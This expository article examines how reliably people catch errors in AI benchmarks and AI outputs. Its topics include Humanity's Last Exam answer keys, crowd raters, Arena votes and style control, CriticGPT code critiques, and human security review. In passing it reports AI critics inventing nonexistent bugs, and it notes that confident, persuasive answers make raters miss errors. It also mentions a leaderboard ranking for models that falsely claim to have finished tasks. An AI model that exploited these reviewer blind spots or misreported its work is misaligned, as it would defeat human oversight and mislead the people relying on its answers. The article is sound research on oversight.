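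The reviewers of questions for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees in their fields. One to three of them helped the contributor improve each question, and then the organisers or other trained reviewers decided whether to accept it. Reviewers concentrated on whether a question met the guidelines, for example by having a single clear answer. They did not have to verify a rationale fully if doing so would take more than five minutes, according to the 2025 paper *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan, Gatti and colleagues. Its appendix puts a review at about three to five minutes. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the same policy but omits the five-minute figure.

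The policy saved a lot of work. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. An hour on each would have taken 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person, while five minutes on each takes less than 1,100 hours.

The organisers knew that errors could get through, and before the release they recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They used the results to find and fix similar problems elsewhere in the benchmark, then did the same with another 200. When a student challenged an answer, the organisers, the contributor and the student discussed it until they agreed. In the end, the organisers estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the published answers. If all 385 of those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score less than 85%.

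### Outside audits

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported a higher error rate in 2025. It found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the official answers to the text-only biology and chemistry questions. FutureHouse had noticed mistakes while testing its agents on the questions, and a team of experts then compared the answers and rationales with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of human review and AI-backed analysis.

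An answer can contradict a published paper and still be right. The organisers accepted questions based on contributors' unpublished experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. They also point out that the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is the most plausible option on the list, whereas some outside reviewers looked for evidence as if the questions were open-ended. But FutureHouse's method could also miss a wrong answer if no published work contradicts it.

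The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted every question that even one reviewer disputed. They prefer the lower figure because in several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. On their count, 7 out of every 25 disputed questions were acceptable. But the procedure also let contributors defend their answers, and a persuasive contributor could sometimes get reviewers to drop a valid objection.

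Other subjects have similar problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, because some revisions corrected only the rationale. But the team also tested AI models before and after the revision, and the results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gained 29.9 percentage points on these questions and 7.8 points on the full set. If these questions account for the whole gain, they make up about 26% of the set (7.8 / 29.9). The results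 for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

Reviewers could leave the rationales partly unverified, and these were invalid more often than the answers. Among the questions that Zhai's team did not approve unchanged, about two thirds of the rationales in maths and in biology and medicine were invalid, compared with under 40% of the answers. A flawed rationale doesn't affect a model's score if the answer is right, but it suggests that few people had followed the reasoning to the end.

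### Two disputed answers

Some disputes depend on what the question means. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a reader comment by Metacelsus on the FutureHouse audit, quotes a question asking which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon. Physicists in Russia first made it in 2002, but they have produced only a few atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. There was probably no oganesson on Earth for almost all of that year. Chemists also predict that it would be a solid at room temperature. Someone who excludes it for either reason would answer radon, the rarest noble gas in nature. Metacelsus complains that the contributors were aiming for "gotchas" instead of deep questions.

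Other errors are easier to settle. Zhai and colleagues give an example about speculative decoding, a method for making language models faster. A quick draft model proposes the next token, and a slower target model accepts the proposal with probability

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

Here P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the two models assign to the proposed token. If the draft model gives it 40% and the target model gives it 30%, the target model accepts it 75% of the time. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The official answer was "less than 1". According to the rationale, the chips perform slightly different calculations for the two roles, so the probabilities do not match exactly.

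Zhai's team changed the answer to exactly 1, because identical models assign identical probabilities and the ratio is therefore always 1. An actual computer might reach a rate slightly below 1 because its calculations differ, but those differences come from the hardware, and the question was about the method.

A reviewer who knows the formula can work this out in under a minute, so the five-minute rule does not explain how the answer passed review. The true but irrelevant detail about chips may have made the rationale more convincing, especially to someone who was not expected to verify it.

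### How the AI filter concentrated wrong answers

The organisers also set an unusual entry requirement to keep out easy questions. They accepted a question only if leading AI models got it wrong. Every model tested had to fail a question with a short exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. This requirement could have filled the benchmark with errors before anyone reviewed it, because a model was also marked wrong when it gave the right answer and the contributor's answer was wrong.

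Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5% of them are miskeyed, meaning that the official answer is wrong. The models fail 20% of the sound questions. They fail 95% of the miskeyed ones, because they can pass only by matching the contributor's mistake. Reviewers then catch a quarter of the miskeyed questions, about the same rate as Godlee's reviewers, and reject no sound ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

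| | Submitted | Kept by the AI filter | Kept after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 9,500 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Miskeyed questions | 500 | 475 | 356 |
| Share miskeyed | 5% | 20% | 16% |

The filter removes four fifths of the sound questions but hardly any of the miskeyed ones, so the share of miskeyed questions rises from 5% to 20%. Reviewers would have to catch 79% of the miskeyed questions to bring that share back to 5%. The final share of 16% is close to the organisers' estimate of 15.4%, but the match proves nothing because the inputs are invented.

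With better models, a higher proportion of the questions that reached reviewers would have wrong answer keys. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, the filter would keep 475 of those and 475 miskeyed ones, so half would be miskeyed.

The effect is much weaker if most sound submissions are too hard for the models. If the models fail 60% of the sound questions instead of 20%, only about 8% of the questions kept are miskeyed. The real failure rate is uncertain. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed the question in about 13,000 of them, or 19%. But contributors could revise a question and try again, so the share of separate questions that the models eventually failed must have been higher.

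Revising questions could introduce errors. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of answer choices. Contributors also had reason to keep trying, because the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted. A contributor who had made a mistake would see that no model gave the same answer and might think the question was excellent. FutureHouse also blamed the wrong answers on the incentives used to build the benchmark.

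Disagreement with AI models can also help find errors. Zhai's team had several models attempt each question eight times and treated extreme disagreement with the official answer as a reason to look more closely. However, if the models' answers influenced which official answers the team changed, and what it changed them to, some of the models' later improvement may come from that influence. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

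### Whether longer reviews would catch more errors

The five-minute rule may not fully explain why reviewers approved flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The people who later found many of the errors spent longer on the questions, but they also had different tasks. The reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines, while the students had to solve each question in full and FutureHouse's experts looked for contradictions in the literature. Either group might have found more errors than the reviewers even in the same amount of time.

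The audits also cannot show how often the reviewers caught wrong answers, because they covered only questions that had passed review. If the reviewers rejected 385 miskeyed questions and let another 385 through, their detection rate was 50%. If they rejected 3,465 and let 385 through, it was 90%. Either rate is consistent with the 15.4% that the organisers found.

Even without a five-minute limit, the *BMJ* reviewers missed around 70% to 75% of the major errors. They might have missed more in five minutes, but neither Godlee's test nor Schroter's compared short reviews with long ones.

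An experiment could settle whether more time alone would help reviewers catch wrong answers. The experimenter would take questions whose answers several specialists have confirmed, replace some of the answers with plausible wrong ones, and leave the rest alone to measure false alarms. The experimenter would then randomly give reviewers either five minutes or an hour per question and tell half of each group to verify the answer. The other half would get the original instructions to check the question against the guidelines. If the extra time helped only the reviewers told to verify, relaxing the five-minute rule would achieve little unless the organisers also changed the instructions.

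## Crowd raters and factual errors in chatbot answers

Unlike the *BMJ*'s reviewers, who were experts and set their own pace, crowd workers who rate chatbot answers often know little about the subject and are usually paid by the item. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how many factual errors such raters report. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and accepted only people with a 100% approval rating from earlier jobs. The raters judged language models' responses to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something.

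One group of raters checked each answer for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, inconsistency with the request, repetition and refusal to answer. They marked each kind as present or absent, and their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A second group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. The typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, raters had to read the request and both answers and work through the checklist twice, so few can have looked up more than one or two facts.

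The raters paid at least some attention. Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in an answer the model had written for a different request, and raters scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced the individual marks, much like the halo effect in essay grading.

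Factual errors had little influence on the overall scores. When the researchers used the first group's error marks to predict the second group's scores, refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Overall ratings measure preference, so this result doesn't show how often raters detected the errors.

### Confident and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew it well. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some answers had no style instruction. Because the instructions might change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error.

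The table gives the share of answers that the crowd and the researchers marked as faulty. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when models had to sound cautious.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
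| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd raters marked factual errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones, although the researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers. If the researchers also found errors in every answer the crowd marked, the crowd caught 57% of the faulty cautious answers, 21% of the faulty answers written with no style instruction and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. If some of the marks were false alarms, the real detection rates are lower.

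Individual raters probably caught more errors than these figures suggest. About four people judged each answer, and the researchers used the majority verdict, counting a tie as half. If each rater independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, the measured rate would be only about 22%.

The researchers' own figures are also less precise than they look, because they rest on only about 60 answers for each of the five styles. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is a difference of two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could recognise the tone. The crowd's figures rest on about 300 answers per style before exclusions, so the fall in errors marked by the crowd is more certain than the rise in real errors. Even if tone had no effect on the real error rate, the crowd would have missed more errors in the assertive answers.

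Trust in a confident tone may be only part of the explanation. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer facts, so a rater could check a larger share of those facts in the same three minutes.

Raters also missed errors that they could have found without a search engine, and lack of knowledge can't explain these misses. To find an inconsistency in a summary, a rater only has to compare the summary with the article in the request. The crowd marked inconsistencies in 2.6% of the assertive answers, while the researchers marked them in 19.3%. The crowd even overlooked repetition, marking it in 1.2% of those answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

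People also gave assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. The error checklist did seem to help. Raters who had completed it gave overall scores that followed the errors they marked more closely than the second group's scores did. A checklist can therefore make errors count for more in a score, but only if raters notice them.

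Crowd raters can be inattentive even when they are carefully selected. For *Real-World Summarization*, a 2025 study of errors in long texts, researchers paid almost £800 for annotations, screened participants and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the check, although it was designed to be simple and visible.

### Planted errors in factual and reasoning answers

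Hosking and colleagues had to decide for themselves which answers were wrong. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by planting errors. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, such as one about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Then they changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one answer of each pair.

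Three people compared the answers. They called 18% of the comparisons a tie and chose the sounder answer in about 77% of the rest, so roughly 63% of all their judgements favoured the sounder answer and 19% favoured the one with planted errors. They would have produced the same result if they had noticed an error in 44% of the pairs and otherwise guessed or declared a tie. This is only a rough estimate of how often they noticed errors, because they were choosing the answer they preferred and could have noticed a wrong date but still chosen that answer for its writing.

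Findeis and colleagues also built an automatic checker based on SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. A language model splits an answer into individual claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. It then searches the web and decides whether the results support the claim. The checker can go through every claim, which a hurried rater doesn't have time to do.

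Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert raters. When the checker and the raters disagree in such a comparison, someone has to decide which was right, and researchers are not neutral judges of their own method. Planted errors largely remove this problem. With the checker, GPT-4o chose the sounder answer in 81% of the pairs, compared with 63% when a short prompt just asked it to pick the better one. However, it reached 78% without searching when a longer prompt told it, among other things, to write its own answer first, so much of the improvement didn't depend on search. The checker can also be wrong, since a language model has to interpret the search results.

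Raters can miss planted errors even when the answer contains everything they need to spot them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 24 professionals earning $70 an hour judged 15 chatbot answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could see that the two did not match. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. The table shows the researchers' estimates, with 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates, and the d′ values calculated from those estimates.

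| Length of answer | Faulty answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 28% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 20% | 0.32 |

Participants rejected sound short answers about as often as faulty ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", but there were only seven faulty answers, two or three at each length. One confusing question could produce much of the pattern, especially because the short, medium and long answers were about different questions. The evidence for low detection rates is stronger than the evidence for an advantage of medium length.

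Oliveira and colleagues offer one explanation for misses like these. They concluded that their evaluators often skimmed answers or matched keywords, so an answer that mentioned the right country or institution seemed relevant. Some questions in their last round were about things that didn't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. All three evaluators were academics, so a lack of education doesn't explain the misses. The researchers inferred the skimming from scores and comments rather than observing it, and they did not calculate a detection rate.

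### What a vote rewards

Public leaderboards require even less checking. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

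Visitors have an advantage over hired raters because they know what they wanted from their question. But they may not know the right answer, and they have little reason to look it up. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that such sites attract people with free access to chatbots and give them no explicit incentive to vote carefully.

Careless voting is less harmful when it is random. If careful voters would prefer model A to model B 70% of the time and a fifth of all votes are random, A still wins 66% of the votes. A preference that many voters share, such as a liking for long or confident answers, does not cancel out however many people vote.

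In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's developers tested the quality of its votes by asking experts to fact-check pairs of answers with search engines and choose the better one. The experts agreed with the voters in 72% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The developers attribute most of the gap, which they put at 5 to 10 percentage points, to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

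The rate at which voters miss factual errors may be higher than this gap, because many pairs contain no factual error that would decide the vote. If such an error should decide one pair in five, a gap of 5 to 10 points would mean that voters chose wrongly in a quarter to a half of those pairs, beyond the normal disagreement between experts.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. They found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

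Voters may reward citations without opening them to check the claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, respectively). These are correlations, so voters may have preferred heavily cited answers for some other reason.

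Voters on other platforms were more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, voters favoured answers with supporting citations and were less likely to choose answers with irrelevant ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. Readers can spot such a mismatch in the answer itself, but they usually have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

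### Adjusting votes for length and layout

If voters favour long, neatly formatted answers, a leaderboard can try to subtract that preference. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced such a correction in *Does style matter?* (2024). The usual ranking gives each model a strength β and predicts votes with the same logistic formula that reward models use. Style control adds four terms:

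P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms compare the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each term is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so 500 words against 520 gives a small value (0.02) and 20 against 40 a large one (0.33). LMSYS then rescales the values to make the features comparable. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights γ together, and the new ranking uses only the strengths.

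Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one rescaled unit longer has a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. Many models had similar scores, so this modest advantage was enough to move some of them a long way in the ranking. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

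As with school essays, longer answers may deserve some of their extra votes. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may be both longer and better. Adjusting for length could penalise a model for being helpful. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

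None of these adjustments measures whether an answer is true. Suppose two answers have the same length and layout, but one gives a false date in a more confident tone. All four style terms are zero, so if voters prefer the false answer, it gets full credit for the win.

Developers who can't wait for human votes often use a language model as the judge, but it may also rate longer answers higher. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model won against its own standard answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

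Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each request. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate how often the model would win with answers as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. The researchers also limited the weight on length, because a developer could otherwise cheat by cutting off the model's worst answers, whose losses the regression would then attribute to their short length.

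The correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The benchmark therefore predicts human votes better, but not necessarily accuracy. Dubois and colleagues caution that internet users may focus on surface features rather than qualities that are hard to measure, such as factual accuracy.

### Voting and checking in 2026

The models in these early experiments are out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current chatbots. Today's raters have fewer errors to find, so they may also show the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

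Human votes have become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena added an alignment ranking in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking covers whether models misattribute statements or facts and whether they falsely claim to have finished a task. A voter who only reads the answer would have trouble judging either.

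*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses Arena votes to argue that people's standards have risen. But voters may have become stricter without getting better at spotting errors.

Some researchers now measure directly whether a chatbot's explanation helps people check its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested different formats for presenting a model's reasoning on 50 people. It measured which formats participants preferred, how well they verified answers and how closely their trust matched the model's reliability, and a format that did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on the others. A developer who asks users which format they like may therefore choose one that doesn't help them find errors. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) also found that the length of an explanation influenced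 people's trust in the answer.

More accurate models will not necessarily make errors easier for raters to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu (2026) proposes error verifiability, a measure of whether the justification for an answer helps a reader judge if the answer is right. Gains in accuracy alone did not improve error verifiability.

*LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) tested another approach, a tool that prompts people to verify an answer line by line. The 16 participants became better at filtering out distorted claims, but checking took more time and mental effort than with a tool that told them whether the answer was correct.

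## Programmers and bugs in code

Programmers can test an answer by running it, which an essay grader cannot do. In the OpenAI study of AI critics, McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers plenty of time and let them run the code, look things up in manuals and decline any example. The reviewers declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. They were contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers for training, with a median of five years' experience with Python.

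Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT for a second person to find. Answers of this kind averaged just under 400 tokens, and the median review took about 50 minutes, or roughly seven and a half seconds per token. Raters who answered reading questions for Wen and colleagues had less than a twentieth of a second per token.

The reviewers still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. The paper charts the detection rates without giving exact figures, but all versions of the two models caught somewhere between 60% and 90% of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat the models. However, these reviewers were a representative sample of the experienced contractors OpenAI used for ChatGPT, so what they miss matters more for training than what the best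 programmers could find.

### Why 50 minutes was not enough

McAleese and colleagues looked through the human reviews and gave three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance. People made fewer comments than the models. They sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as how a particular Python library behaves. Some of the bugs were also hard to spot. The order is the researchers' judgement, since they did not test the reasons separately.

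Short reviews after such a long time suggest that some reviewers stopped looking too early. Reviewers can't tell from a list of problems whether it is complete, so they have no clear point at which to stop. For example, a reviewer might run the function from the first section that returns the same empty list n times, see the expected empty lists, complain that the function's name is not very descriptive, and move on. The complaint may be fair, but the bug appears only when someone edits one of the lists. That test takes seconds, but reviewers would think to try it only if they already suspected that the lists were connected. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters who wrote their own tests for programs also had to guess which inputs to try.

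A code reviewer may stop looking after finding one serious bug, as a journal reviewer may after finding a fatal flaw in a paper.

Missing knowledge is a different problem because it lowers the chance that a check would find the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much this can matter to AI reviewers. In each experiment, the reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Some were textbook bugs, such as a binary search that ends at the wrong point. Others broke an industry convention that nobody could infer from the code alone. For example, one function divided an annual insurance premium by 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. If the premium is $3,660 in a leap year, 100 days of cover should cost $1,000, but the function would charge $1,002.74.

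Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the AI model and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little. A human reviewer who doesn't know the insurance convention could also miss the error, even after studying that line for an hour.

### Bugs that had already escaped an AI critic

The rule that an AI critic had to miss each planted bug at least once in three attempts also lowered the detection rate. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the bug qualifies with probability

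1 − p³

In an invented example, an easy bug that the critic catches 95% of the time qualifies 14% of the time, while a harder bug that it catches half the time qualifies 88% of the time. Suppose contractors think of equal numbers of each, and human reviewers catch 80% of the easy bugs and 20% of the hard ones. The reviewers would catch 50% of all the bugs but only 28% of those that qualify. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, but a low detection rate on qualifying bugs still exaggerates how often people miss ordinary ones.

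Contractors chose bugs that an AI had missed, which should have hurt the models at least as much as the human reviewers, so this selection does not explain why the models did better. CriticGPT was trained on similar planted bugs, but ChatGPT also did better than the reviewers without such training.

The models' advantage was smaller on natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on these bugs and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs.

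### Finding more by complaining more

Part of the models' advantage came from flagging problems more readily. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial or invented problems. Both models invented problems much more often than people did. Since every program in the comparison contained a known bug, there is no false alarm rate for correct code, and we can't calculate d′ to separate a better ability to detect bugs from a lower threshold for reporting a problem.

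The researchers built a way to adjust this threshold. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn

Here r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages the critique flags, and λ is the bonus for each one. A critique that flags three passages and scores 2.0 beats one that flags five and scores 1.5 when λ is 0.2 (2.6 against 2.5), but loses when λ is 0.3 (2.9 against 3.0). CriticGPT flagged about four passages on average at the setting the researchers mainly used. They do not know which setting would produce the best training data.

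OpenAI later preferred fewer complaints in a tool for working programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The C terms are the effort a correct comment saves, the effort of checking a comment, and the damage a false one does. If a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment that is 60% likely to be right saves an average of 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes. At 30%, the average is 9 − 5 − 7 = −3 minutes, so the tool should not post the comment.

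OpenAI accepted a modestly lower detection rate for this tool because programmers stop using one that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks it uses while training models, it prefers to catch as many errors as possible and puts up with more false alarms.

### Starting from an AI's critique

McAleese and colleagues also gave some reviewers a critique from CriticGPT to edit. These assisted reviewers left out fewer clear and severe problems than people working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted critiques about 60% of the time. The assisted reviewers reported more invented problems than unassisted people, but fewer than CriticGPT alone.

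Reviewers often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but they less often added their own. A draft critique seems to turn an open-ended search into a series of claims to check, much as the highlighted route did in the maze experiment. People can check those claims well and still miss bugs the draft leaves out. The combined reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the reviewers mainly helped by removing false complaints.

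OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a problem that the AI has invented. Contractors agreed with 24% of CriticGPT's complaints that something was seriously wrong with the "flawless" training answers described in the first section, and some of those agreements may have been mistakes of this kind. CriticGPT's success is still notable because most of those answers did not involve code, the subject of its training. The researchers also found that they caught more real problems and saw fewer invented ones when they began with the answers whose critiques got the highest reward model scores. An employer could use such scores to decide which answers a person should check.

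In another experiment, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution to a competition programming problem. The contractors saw two solutions, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic made only one attempt at each critique.

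Reviewers could also form their own opinion before they see the AI's. In an audit of a coding benchmark, OpenAI used AI agents to investigate the tasks, then had five experienced software engineers independently judge each flagged task before seeing the AI's findings. This protects against anchoring on the AI's view, but each flagged task needs five engineers instead of one.

### Looking for security flaws

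In their main experiment, McAleese and colleagues asked reviewers to look for any kind of problem. Other researchers have asked programmers to look only for security flaws, and those programmers also missed many of them.

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley doctoral dissertation on software vulnerabilities, describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers checked the code of a small web application by hand. The code had seven known flaws, including some that would let an attacker send commands to the database through an ordinary input field. None of the reviewers found all seven. Their results were poor overall and varied widely, but reviewers with more experience or education did no better.

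Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how willing they were to complain, as with the AI critics. Hiring the reviewers who find the most real flaws might therefore also bring the most false alarms.

Many reviewers do not think about security unless someone mentions it. *Less is More* (2022) tested this with code that contained two vulnerabilities. Among developers given no special instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Among those told to focus on security, some of whom also got a checklist, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. One participant admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

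The instruction took almost no effort and raised detection of the harder flaw about fifteen-fold. These figures don't count false alarms, so the instruction may also have made reviewers suspicious of safe code. A reviewer who concentrates on security may pay less attention to other bugs.

Asking developers about their habits would not have revealed the problem. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on software where security mattered. When the researchers asked what the developers looked for in code review, only 9 mentioned security. After the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it.

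### Programmers and ChatGPT's explanations

A chatbot usually explains its code, and the explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked each answer against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

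Few of these errors would have stopped a program from starting. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors (mistakes in the grammar of a programming language), which a computer usually reports at once. Errors of logic made up 48%, and wrong uses of a library or function made up 39%. In many cases ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, so even code that ran without errors could solve the wrong problem.

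Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They missed incorrect answers 39% of the time.

Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five of the eight questions, which left around four minutes to read each question, judge two answers and fill in the ratings. The researchers told participants to aim for quality rather than quantity, and every participant ran code from at least one answer. But they could hardly have tested everything in that time, and they often missed errors that they would have had to run the code or read long documentation to catch.

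The 39% figure is rough. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, and participants rated 56 pairs, so they probably made about 35 judgements of the wrong ones. If those judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the judgements came from only 12 people and covered only five answers.

When participants learned they had missed an error, seven said ChatGPT's thorough, logical and readable explanations had persuaded them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. A real link could easily go undetected in a sample this small, though the hired security reviewers showed a similar pattern.

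Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Of all the ChatGPT answers in the test, 63% were wrong. The difference is small enough to be chance, so participants may not have been drawn to errors, but they do not seem to have preferred ChatGPT's answers more often when those answers were right.

### More code than people can read

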